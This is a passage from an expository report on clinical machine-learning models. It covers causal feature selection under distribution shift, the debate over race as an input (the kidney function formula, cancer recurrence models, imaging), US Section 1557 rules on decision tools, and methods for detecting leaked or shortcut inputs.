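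A less accurate model could still be more stable, so Nastl and Hardt also measured how much accuracy each model lost in the new group. On seven tasks the loss was significantly smaller with all inputs than with only causal inputs. The loss was smaller with causal inputs on just one task, predicting death in hospital, because that model predicted that everyone would survive.

Nastl and Hardt also tested five specialised methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, that search the training groups for relationships that hold in all of them. On the eight tasks with enough groups to try these methods, none did better than ordinary models trained with the arguably causal inputs. The researchers checked how they had sorted the inputs by moving single inputs in and out of the causal sets and by trying 500 random subsets of inputs per task. The only exceptions to their findings came from a task about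 schoolwork.

The results are strong evidence against keeping only inputs that are certainly causes, but weaker evidence against the theory behind it. A patient's chance of surviving intensive care clearly depends on more than age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, so the causal set does not meet the theory's assumption that the data include every direct cause. The arguably causal set comes closer to meeting it, but in four of the eight health tasks it leaves out at most four inputs, too few to show much. Two-thirds of the arguably causal inputs for predicting death in hospital are also care-process signals, because they record when staff took a measurement rather than its result.

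### Why the other inputs helped

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the "causal" inputs in this study were often the unstable ones. Nastl and Hardt had published a measure of how much each input's link to the outcome differed between the training groups and the new group. Machlanski and colleagues looked at the three tasks in which models with only causal inputs did worst compared with models with all inputs: income, public health insurance and voting. Nastl and Hardt had labelled many of the inputs with the largest changes causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race for income, and age for public insurance. Many non-causal inputs barely changed, so a model with all inputs could rely on them.

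Because true causal mechanisms should stay the same, Machlanski and colleagues inferred that the labels were wrong or that the data lacked some causes. This explains the result, but it doesn't help a developer choose inputs in advance, because measuring which links have changed requires outcomes from the new group. Also, none of the three tasks predicts a medical outcome. The two teams disagree less than it seems, since Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs.

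*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific explanation, based on a hidden confounder, which is an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome. The paper assumes that this variable is more common in some settings than in others. An input that doesn't cause the outcome can then be useful because it gives information about the hidden variable.

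Frailty is a plausible medical example. Suppose a hospital doesn't record it, but frail patients take more medicines and die more often. The number of medicines may have no effect on survival, so a strict causal selection would drop it. But that number is the only sign of frailty in the record, and without it the model would underestimate deaths at a hospital with frailer patients.

In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, ignoring the hidden variable reversed the relationship a model found between an input and the outcome. The outcome rose with the input within every setting, but a regression on the pooled data found that it fell, because settings with high values of the input had low values of the hidden variable. Adding an input that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions in new settings. Reddy and colleagues also proved that in such cases a model has to learn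 relationships specific to each setting and cannot rely only on those common to all of them.

The slides *When Shifts Happen*, by the same team (Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues), compare the three sets of inputs. In new settings, boosted trees were 69.9% accurate with causal inputs, 76.7% with arguably causal inputs and 77.0% with all inputs. A plain neural network was 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3% accurate, respectively. The large loss in accuracy therefore comes from keeping only the few certain causes. Leaving out only the inputs that are implausible as causes made almost no difference, and may have helped the neural network slightly.

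### How large must the change be?

Machlanski and colleagues show when each approach wins with simulated data from this equation:

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

Here *x* is the causal input, **r** is a list of other inputs, and *s* sets the strength and direction of their link to the outcome. The researchers trained linear regressions with *s* = 1. The regression with all inputs did better when tested at *s* = 1, but the regression with only *x* did better at *s* = −1, where the link was reversed.

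For example, suppose there is only one other input, *r*, that *a* and *b* are both 1, and that *x*, *r* and the noise are independent with variance 1. With enough training data, the regression on both inputs learns to predict *x* + *r*. In a new setting, its prediction is off by (*s* − 1)*r* plus the noise, so its expected squared error is (*s* − 1)² + 1. The regression on *x* alone predicts *x*, which is off by *sr* plus the noise, so its expected squared error is *s*² + 1.

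| Strength of the link in the new setting (*s*) | Error with all inputs | Error with the causal input only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 (half as strong) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Using all inputs is better as long as the link keeps more than half of its original strength. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, using all inputs also gave the best accuracy in new settings, except when a large change affected only the anti-causal inputs. In that case, causal inputs did better.

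A developer can also choose a compromise, such as giving *r* half of its trained weight, which makes the error (*s* − 0.5)² + 1. If the developer expects the link to weaken or vanish but never to reverse, *s* lies between 0 and 1, and the compromise has a worst-case error of 1.25, compared with 2 for each of the other models. If the link might fully reverse, the compromise has a worst-case error of 3.25, and dropping *r* is safer.

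*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for linear models that aims for stable prediction without first identifying the causes. The method uses data from two settings and measures how a model's error differs between them. The researchers treat stable prediction and finding causes as separate goals. Their stability guarantees need only weak assumptions about the data, while a causal interpretation also needs the invariance conditions.

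In the simulation's equation, the outcome depends directly on **r**, which would normally make **r** a cause with an unstable effect. The table therefore compares a stable input with an unstable one, and a real cause can be unstable too.

### Diagnosis needs anti-causal inputs

A model that predicts who will develop a disease in ten years can rely mainly on causes, because the disease has had few effects yet. Diagnosing a current illness requires its effects as inputs. Fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray are all effects of pneumonia, so a rule that admits only causal inputs would exclude them.

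Keeping only causal inputs would discard a lot of predictive information. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients in a clinic have pneumonia, and a certain chest sound occurs in 80 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900. Of the 170 patients with the sound, 80 (47%) have pneumonia. Of the 830 without it, 20 (2.4%) do. If the patients are otherwise alike, a model limited to causes such as age and smoking gives all of them a risk of 10%.

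Nastl and Hardt's results fit this. The anti-causal inputs were useless alone and did extremely badly in the new group on two of the five tasks. But adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new group on all five tasks, including diabetes and high blood pressure.

The link between a disease and its symptoms can also stay stable when the disease becomes more common. If a winter outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 10% to 30%, the sound is still present in 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. The risk for a patient with the sound rises from 47% to 77%, so the original model now underestimates it. The developer can correct this without retraining by rescaling the odds to the new rate of disease, as Kina and Petersen did for chest drains. The correction fails if the disease starts to look different, as lung cancer does when screening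 finds it earlier.

Some symptoms may therefore be safe to use and others not. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with a skin cancer example that has two causes and two symptoms. A developer wants to use a model on patients with a different skin tone. One symptom looks different on the new patients, and the other may too. If the second symptom doesn't, a model that uses it with both causes is also invariant, and will probably be more accurate than one that uses only the causes.

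Kostin and colleagues propose to settle such questions with data from a few patients in the new setting whose outcomes are known. The developer trains one model for each plausible set of inputs on the original data, then uses the new patients to choose between the models or combine them. For linear regression, they proved that the number of new patients required is inversely proportional to the difference in error between the models. With fewer patients, no algorithm can reliably match the better model. Knowledge of causes is therefore most useful when the settings differ greatly, because the candidate models then differ greatly in error.

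The phrase "causal feature selection" can mislead, because the selected inputs may include effects of the outcome as well as causes. Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, a survey that recommends the approach for high-stakes uses, define it as finding the outcome's Markov blanket. This consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. For lung cancer, it could include smoking as a cause, a cough as an effect and a cold as another cause of the cough. Once a model has these inputs, the rest of the record adds nothing to its predictions. The Markov blanket suits diagnosis well, but the effects it includes can change between hospitals, so it lacks the stability that is the main argument for using causes alone.

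### Can hospital data reveal which inputs are stable?

Developers can test for invariance in the data instead of relying on expert judgement. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) extends a method, invariant causal prediction, to outcomes such as survival time. The method fits a model to every subset of the inputs and tests whether the model's errors are related to the setting a patient comes from. It rejects the subsets where they are related and selects the inputs that appear in every remaining subset.

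The researchers tried this on 9,105 critically ill adults, 68% of whom died during up to five and a half years of follow-up. The eight inputs included age, sex, cancer, diabetes and a coma score, and the "setting" was the number of other illnesses a patient had. The full set of inputs was clearly not invariant, and the method selected only age and cancer.

This doesn't show that the coma score has no effect on survival. The method is designed to avoid selecting inputs that are not causes, if its assumptions hold, and as a result it misses many that are. Age and cancer alone would make a crude prognostic model. Kook and colleagues also applied the method to about ten real datasets and often got no inputs, because either every subset passed the test or none did. When Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six of their tasks, it selected inputs in only one. Another algorithm in their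 study selected the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is a result of unemployment.

The method also can't handle a large record. Eight inputs have 256 subsets, but the 40 inputs of the sepsis task have more than a trillion.

### What happens when the treatment changes?

Whether a model built on causes keeps working depends on which part of health care has changed. The examples in this table come mostly from Butler and colleagues:

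| Change | Effect on the data | Does a model that uses only causes still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients become older | Age is higher, but its effect on risk is the same | Yes |
| Screening finds lung cancer earlier | Weight loss becomes a weaker sign of cancer | Yes, if screening doesn't affect who receives a diagnosis |
| Patients report their own weight instead of staff weighing them | Body mass index becomes less accurate | Not if it is one of the causes in the model |
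| Doctors adopt a new treatment protocol | Similar patients have different outcomes | Not unless the treatment is an input |
| Experts redefine sepsis | Similar patients get different labels | No |

Nastl and Hardt's health tasks mostly test the kind of change in the first row. They split patients by race, weight, insurance, income, route of admission or time in intensive care, and none of the splits compares patients before and after a change in treatment. Medicare mainly insures people aged 65 and over, so the split by insurance mostly separates older patients from younger ones. All of these patients were in the same Boston hospital, where the same staff ordered tests by the same habits, so a model that had learned those habits would have lost little accuracy when moved from one group to the other.

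The benchmark therefore supports using all inputs when a model is used on a different mix of patients under the same care. It can't show whether using all inputs is safe when the care changes.

Causal selection would not solve that problem either. Suppose 30% of patients with kidney failure die under current care, and a new drug cuts this to 15%. Kidney failure is a cause of death, so it stays in the model, which continues to predict 30%. (Asthma would also pass a causal test, although it misled the pneumonia model.) In the theory's terms, the drug is a direct cause missing from the data. Past records can't show its effect, so the developer would have to get an estimate from a clinical trial.

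A direct test would be to train models with different sets of inputs on records from before a change in protocol, then evaluate them on records from after it. *From Signals to Causes* calls for such evaluations, under simulated or real interventions. The 2026 papers by Kostin, Berarducci and their colleagues focus on theory for linear models.

Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods might prove useful in two medical cases. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. The other is a 2019 study in which Nestor and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, which changed how it recorded many measurements, and models trained on the raw data became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate if the researchers first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts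 defined by experts, which combined different entries for the same bodily measurement into one input. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this would support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. A simpler explanation is that the grouping worked because concepts such as heart rate kept the same meaning after the software changed. Feature engineering protected these models without requiring the researchers to discard non-causal inputs.

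## Should race be an input?

Race can be a useful input when it directs more care to patients who need it, but it has also delayed care. A race term in the standard formula for kidney function made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result. Leaving race out of a model of bowel cancer recurrence made it miss more recurrences among Hispanic and Asian patients. Removing race as an input doesn't guarantee that a model ignores it, because a neural network can infer race from an X-ray.

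### Why race predicts outcomes without causing them

Race is the most disputed input because it is a social category that still correlates with many medical outcomes. It often stands in for something missing from the record. Patients of one race may have worse cancer outcomes because they have less access to care and doctors find their tumours later, or because they breathe more polluted air. Race can also stand in for measurement error. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high in people with dark skin.

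In all these cases race, like the number of medicines in the frailty example, is a proxy for a hidden variable. It becomes a less reliable proxy if access improves or a hospital buys better oximeters. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, a paper on work at the Veterans Health Administration, treats race as a proxy for structural racism that can help researchers find health disparities, but as an imprecise proxy for biological differences.

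### The race term in kidney function

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when they filter less.

A research consortium developed the 2009 formula on data from 8,254 people, according to *Kidney function estimation equations*. At the same measured GFR, Black participants had higher creatinine on average, so the formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. The explanation at the time was that Black Americans had more muscle, but *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* calls this a conjecture.

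The 2021 formula has no race term. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives it as

$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \min\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012\ [\text{if female}]$$

where *S* is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.4, the first bracket equals 1 and the estimate is 142 × 0.2029 × 0.6886 = 19.8. The 2009 formula has the same shape with slightly different constants. For two 60-year-old men, the formulas give:

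| Creatinine | 2009 formula, Black patient | 2009 formula, any other patient | 2021 formula, everyone | Relevant threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 62.8 | 54.2 | 57.5 | Below 60 for three months: chronic kidney disease |
| 3.4 | 21.5 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 20 or below: can start collecting time on the US transplant waiting list |

Under the 2009 formula, a Black man with a creatinine of 1.4 did not meet the threshold for chronic kidney disease, while a white man with the same result did. Because of the multiplier, a Black patient's kidneys also had to deteriorate further before he could join the transplant list. If his estimate fell by 3 points a year, he would join about 13 months later than a white patient with identical blood tests. This delay mattered because waiting time largely determines who gets a kidney.

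The 2021 formula also raised the estimates of patients who are not Black, by about 6% in these examples. A man whose old estimate was 58 therefore now scores above 60 and no longer meets the threshold for kidney disease.

The developers refitted the formula without race instead of just deleting the multiplier, which would have given everyone the estimates in the third column of the table. The new estimates lie between the two old ones. *Cystatin C* reports that the 2021 formula tends to overestimate GFR slightly in people who are not Black and underestimate it slightly in Black people.

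Researchers disagree about how much removing race from the kidney function formula affects its accuracy. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies. Inker and colleagues found that the formula refitted without race put patients in the correct disease stage about as often as the old one, with modest bias remaining. Hsu and colleagues found that leaving race out produced larger bias and poorer accuracy. A joint task force of two American kidney organisations spent ten months weighing accuracy against considerations such as the consequences for care, then recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the refitted 2021 formula (*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*).

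Both research teams suggested measuring cystatin C, a protein in the blood, instead of creatinine. Formulas based on it are about equally accurate whatever the patient's race. Race was in the creatinine formula to correct for things other than kidney function that affect creatinine, and a better input removes the need for the correction.

Twelve health systems in the Philadelphia area stopped using race adjustments in four algorithms, and 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list after the switch to a race-free kidney formula, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Of these, 63 received a kidney during 2023 (Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024)), though some of them might have received one anyway. The new formula did not increase the supply of donor kidneys, so it mainly changed who received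 them. In 2023 the national transplant network also began requiring hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost under the old formula.

### The case for removal

In June 2020, a few weeks after the murder of George Floyd, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones urged doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to reconsider the use of race in 13 clinical algorithms. That September, the chairman of a US House committee asked several medical societies to assess racial bias in their tools (Ethical Psychology, 2024).

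Vyas and colleagues proposed that doctors ask whether strong evidence supports a race adjustment, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains the difference, and whether the adjustment would reduce or worsen inequality. The kidney multiplier does badly on the last two questions. The data did show a difference in creatinine, but the explanation for it was a guess, and the adjustment delayed care for a group that already had worse access to transplants.

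A race term can also help cause the outcome it predicts. An older calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a previous caesarean gave lower estimates for Black and Hispanic women. A doctor who trusted a low estimate might recommend another caesarean, and then no one would find out whether the estimate was wrong. The research network behind the calculator removed race in 2021 (*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*).

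Removing race from a model doesn't always mean more care for minority patients. According to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, the American calculator for heart disease gives Black patients a higher ten-year risk than other patients with the same risk factors, which may lead doctors to prescribe them statins disproportionately often. Taking race out of the calculator would lower their estimated risk, and some would lose a prescription that might have helped them. Even so, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

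### Cancer models that use race

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of leaving race out of a model's inputs. They studied 4,230 patients who had surgery for bowel cancer at Kaiser Permanente Southern California between 2008 and 2013. The models were meant to predict which patients would have a recurrence within three years, so that doctors could follow those patients more closely.

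The researchers compared a model without race to one that included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. Both models flagged anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. This threshold is low because missing a recurrence is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

| Patients | Recurrence within 3 years | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
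|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

(False alarms are the share of patients without a recurrence whom the model flagged.)

Both models had an overall AUROC of 0.75, so a developer who looked only at that number would see no reason to keep race. The benefit of including it appears when the groups are evaluated separately. Multiplying each group's miss rate by its number of recurrences gives roughly 27 missed recurrences among minority patients and 7 among white patients for the model without race, and about 18 and 17 for the model with race. Including race barely changed the total but shifted misses from minority patients to white patients.

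Including race also improved calibration for Black patients. Without it, the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it.

Khor and colleagues concluded that simply omitting race may lead to worse predictions for minority patients, but their results are mixed. Adding race lowered the AUROC for Black patients from 0.79 to 0.76 and widened the gap in false alarm rates between the groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model catches against the needless follow-up it causes, rose for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell for Black and white patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely had a higher net benefit than any of the models. Patient numbers are also small, and the 12.0% miss rate for Hispanic patients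 has a margin of error from 6.0% to 18.6%.

When the researchers used race in more elaborate ways, by letting the effect of every input vary by race or by building a separate model for each group, the AUROC fell for every group, and most for minority patients. Splitting 4,230 patients into four groups leaves few recurrences to learn from in each.

Similarly, *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* found that a model used to decide how often women need screening was well calibrated in all groups only when it included race. Including race led the model to flag a larger share of the Black and Hispanic women who later developed advanced cancer, and a smaller share of the Asian and white women who did.

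Including race can also correct for poor data. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines family history as a predictor of bowel cancer. Patients may report no family history because their relatives had little access to care and were never diagnosed. If this is more common among Black patients, "no family history" is less reassuring for them, but a race-blind model has to treat it as equally reliable for everyone. The study's race-adjusted model could give family history a different weight for Black participants.

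Adding race to the cancer models raised some minority patients' scores and so flagged more of them for extra tests, whereas a higher number from the kidney formula's race multiplier kept Black patients off a transplant list they needed to join. A developer can therefore learn more from checking which patients gain or lose care than from a general rule about race. Sometimes a change that doesn't use race can also narrow a gap. In 2014 the US kidney allocation system began counting waiting time from a patient's first regular dialysis if that came before joining the list. Minority patients had often spent longer on dialysis before joining, and the gap between Black and white patients' rates of joining the list shrank after the change, according to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*.

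### Deleting race does not delete the information

A model without a race input may still receive the patient's postcode, language and type of insurance, all of which correlate with race in the United States. The outcome a model is trained to predict can also reflect racial differences in care. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used commercial algorithm that did not take race as an input but predicted health care costs as a measure of need. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were.

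Race is harder to remove from images than from tabular data, where a developer can delete the column. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans and got AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including images from other hospitals. They checked whether body size or the mix of diseases could explain this, and found that body mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance. The networks could also still predict race from cropped or degraded images, so a developer can't easily blank out the part that reveals it.

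This doesn't hold for every type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were much weaker and did not transfer well. The researchers' experiments suggest that the networks were picking up other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. A model could still use these characteristics to treat the groups differently.

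A network that can recognise race doesn't necessarily rely on it to detect disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied the connection in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, using chest X-rays from six datasets around the world. They confirmed that networks use demographic shortcuts to classify disease. Methods that correct for these shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on patients from the training data. But the models that were fairest on those patients were often not the fairest at new hospitals, where models that encoded the least demographic information often were.

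This is evidence against letting an image model learn race, but it doesn't contradict the cancer studies. Khor and colleagues gave their model race as an input, with a weight that anyone could inspect, and tested it on patients from the health system that supplied the training data. The model's advantage might not hold in another region, where race may reflect different barriers to care.

### What US law requires

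US law does not forbid race as an input. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current rule under Section 1557 in 2024, and § 92.210 of that rule covers decision tools (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024).

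The rule prohibits discrimination through the use of "patient care decision support tools". Since 1 May 2025, it has also required organisations to make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or the other protected characteristics. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools.

The definition covers paper flowcharts for triage as well as software, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains, but only tools that support clinical decisions. Most of the models in the earlier sections would fall under the duty to identify tools, since nearly all of them use age. The 2021 kidney formula would too, since it dropped race but kept age and sex.

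It is less clear whether the duty to identify tools covers a network that infers race from an X-ray. The duty applies to tools with inputs that "measure" a protected characteristic, and pixels don't obviously do that. DLA Piper (2024) notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. The general prohibition on discrimination still applies, but a hospital could review the network's inputs and find nothing to report.

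The provisions on decision tools (§ 92.210) remained in force after a federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025. The court voided the provisions that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the voided provisions, and § 92.210 is not among them. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections the ruling did not affect, including those on race and age.

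It is less clear how strictly HHS will enforce § 92.210. In 2025 the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* pointed to changed priorities, a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online compliance resources. In July 2026 HHS also ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. This liability had covered practices that harm one group more than another, even unintentionally. HHS will now treat statistical disparities only as evidence of possible intent to discriminate.

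LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, points out that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its grounds for race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital can't be sure whether HHS would act against a model that works worse for Black patients. Unintended harm of this kind is the most likely problem with a clinical model, whether or not race is an input.

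HHS still uses Section 1557 in cases about race. HHS (2026) announced in September 2026 that Duke University's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. That case didn't involve a clinical tool, but a hospital that keeps race in a model should expect to have to justify it, even if the purpose is to find more cancers in minority patients.

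## How can harmful inputs be found, and what do regulators require?

Teams can find many harmful inputs without choosing every variable by hand. They can trace when each input appears, train a model on a suspect input alone, and run the finished model silently in the hospital before anyone acts on its predictions. Each of these checks misses some harmful inputs, and the explanations shown to doctors with each prediction have done poorly at exposing them. Major regulators and reporting guidelines call for developers to describe and justify their inputs, but none requires choosing them by hand. The United States will drop one of its main disclosure requirements at the end of December 2026.

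### Recording when each input becomes available

The easiest check doesn't require a model. The team lists the inputs in a table and records who or what creates each entry, when it appears during a stay, whether staff can change it later, and whether the live system can supply it at the hour of prediction. For a blood test, the relevant time is when the result reaches the patient's record, not when a nurse draws the blood.

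People fill in registers from memory and make mistakes, so the team should also check the registers against the live system. It can save a copy of the record at the moment of prediction for, say, 300 patients, and a month later compare the copies with the same patients' rows in the research table. If the diagnosis column is blank in every copy but full in the table, the team has found the billing-code leak without training a model.

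A register with 13,233 rows is impractical, but a model with that many variables usually draws them from a few source tables, such as charted observations, laboratory results and fluids. The team can set one timing rule per table and focus on the exceptions.

The register doesn't catch inputs that arrive on time and still mislead, such as antibiotic orders.

### Training on a suspect input alone

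If an input shouldn't predict the outcome by itself, the team can check whether it does by training a small model on that input alone, using the same patients and the same split as the main model. The Los Angeles experiment tested the count of measurements this way, and ranking X-rays by hospital was the same kind of test.

The test also works on images. In 2020 Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of chest X-rays, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks to detect COVID-19 from the remaining edges. The results were similar to those with whole images, so the image collections must have differed in ways that had nothing to do with the lungs.

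For a yes-or-no input that raises the predicted risk, no training is needed, because the AUROC follows from two proportions:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_0)$$

Here *p*₁ is the share of patients with the outcome who have the entry, and *p*₀ is the share among patients without the outcome. A leaked code that appears for six of every ten patients who died and for no survivors scores 0.80 on its own, which is high enough to raise suspicion.

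A leak that affects few patients is harder to detect. Suppose 500 of 5,000 patients died, and a code appears for five of those 500 and for no survivors. Its AUROC is 0.505, indistinguishable from noise. The team should also check the death rate among patients with the code, which here is 100%, compared with 10% overall. Five deaths out of five would happen by chance about once in 100,000 tries, so even a search through 13,233 such codes would rarely produce one.

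A high score doesn't prove that an input is harmful, since age and lactate also predict death well. It only identifies inputs to investigate. A harmful input can also have a low score. With the invented numbers used earlier for asthma and pneumonia, the asthma input alone would have an AUROC of 0.53 because few patients have asthma, yet relying on it would send those patients home.

### Removing groups of inputs and retesting

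Testing an input alone shows what it could contribute. To see how much a model's accuracy depends on the input, the team retrains the model without it and compares the scores. When Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues retrained a model without mechanical ventilation, the AUROC fell by 0.12. Blanking the input in a finished model is quicker, but the drop may be misleading because the model then receives data unlike anything in its training.

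Removing one input at a time often fails to reveal a harmful input, because the same information can appear in more than one place in a record. Suppose that a billing code and a discharge entry both mark the same six of ten patients who died, and together they raise the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92. If the team removes only one of them, the other still identifies the six patients and the AUROC stays at 0.92. The AUROC falls back to 0.80, revealing the leak, only when the team removes both.

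The team should therefore remove inputs in groups that share an origin, such as clinicians' orders, drugs, billing data, nursing assessments or the timing of tests. With 20 groups, it has to retrain the model 20 times, which is quick for boosted trees but takes a lot of computing time for a large network.

Scores from a second hospital make the results easier to interpret. If removing a group of inputs lowers the AUROC at the first hospital but not at the second, the model was probably using something local. If the AUROC drops at both, the group may be useful, or it may contain a leak that both hospitals share. Removing a group also can't isolate information that several groups carry, as orders and result times do.

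### Curves that clinicians can read and edit

The additive model that exposed the asthma problem is now a standard method, usually called an "explainable boosting machine". It learns its curves one input at a time. A small tree that uses only age slightly corrects the model's current errors, then one that uses only heart rate does the same, and the cycle through the inputs repeats thousands of times. The curve for age is the sum of all the trees that use age. The model also includes heat maps for a few pairs of inputs, such as 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs in the pneumonia model.

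Clinicians then read the curves and delete or redraw the ones that make no sense. In 2022 Wang and colleagues published GAM Changer, a tool that lets clinicians do this on screen and see how each edit affects accuracy.

Hegselmann and colleagues tried the approach in a German hospital in 2022. They predicted which patients would return to intensive care within three days, using 15,589 stays and 169 recorded variables. A team of physicians inspected the learned curves and removed those they considered problematic. The final model used 67 inputs and still had a higher AUROC (0.680) than unedited boosted trees (0.665) and the SAPS II severity score (0.607).

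This is among the better evidence that clinicians can catch bad inputs, but the method requires a list of inputs short enough to read. Related inputs also share an effect, so if wheezing, inhaler use and asthma each carry a third of a misleading pattern, all three curves may look nearly flat. The method doesn't apply to raw images.

### Training that penalises reliance on marked inputs

A developer can't delete a suspect feature from an image as easily as a column from a table, so some researchers mark the feature on each training image and penalise the network for using the marked area.

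A 2017 method by Ross and colleagues adds a penalty to the training error based on the size of the gradient in the marked area. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when an input changes slightly, so the penalty can miss the effects of larger changes. Suppose a network predicts a risk of 30% when a marked pixel has a brightness of 10 or 11, but 70% when its brightness is 50. At 10 the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero, although the network uses the pixel.

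Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient in the neighbourhood instead:

$$\text{loss} = \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \rVert$$

The first term is the ordinary training error for input *x* with outcome *y*. The mask *m* is 1 where someone marked the input as irrelevant and 0 where it matters, ξ is a change of limited size made only to the marked area, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Finding the true maximum is too slow for a large network, so one version of the method tries random changes and takes the worst, while another calculates an upper bound on the maximum.

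Ghitu and colleagues tested the method on real photographs of skin lesions, where networks can learn to rely on bandages, and on small skin images to which they had added a shortcut themselves. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and "worst group" is the group of images on which each network did worst:

| Training | Real photographs, average | Real photographs, worst group | Planted shortcut, worst group |
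|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 51.7 | 48.4 |
| Penalty at a single point (2017) | 72.5 | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| Best earlier combination of methods | 83.3 | 70.9 | 70.1 |
| New penalty, random changes | 87.3 | 78.2 | 69.5 |
| New penalty, upper bound | 85.4 | 71.5 | 78.1 |

The new penalty raised worst-group accuracy on the real photographs by more than 25 points without lowering the average. A different version of it did best on the planted shortcut, and results varied by several points between runs, so a developer would have to try both versions. The researchers also report that marking 20% of the training examples can be enough, which would save work if a person has to draw the masks.

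Another penalty targets a labelled attribute instead of an area. A second classifier learns to predict the patient's sex from the network's internal summary, while the network is trained to make those predictions fail. In Müller and Berens' chest X-ray benchmark, this raised the AUROC on the inverted test set from 0.46 to 0.64, a much smaller gain than rebalancing gave.

Both penalties can be applied only after someone has noticed the shortcut. Marking also works badly when the shortcut overlaps the disease, as when a chest drain crosses the collapsed lung.

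### Tests at other hospitals and in later years

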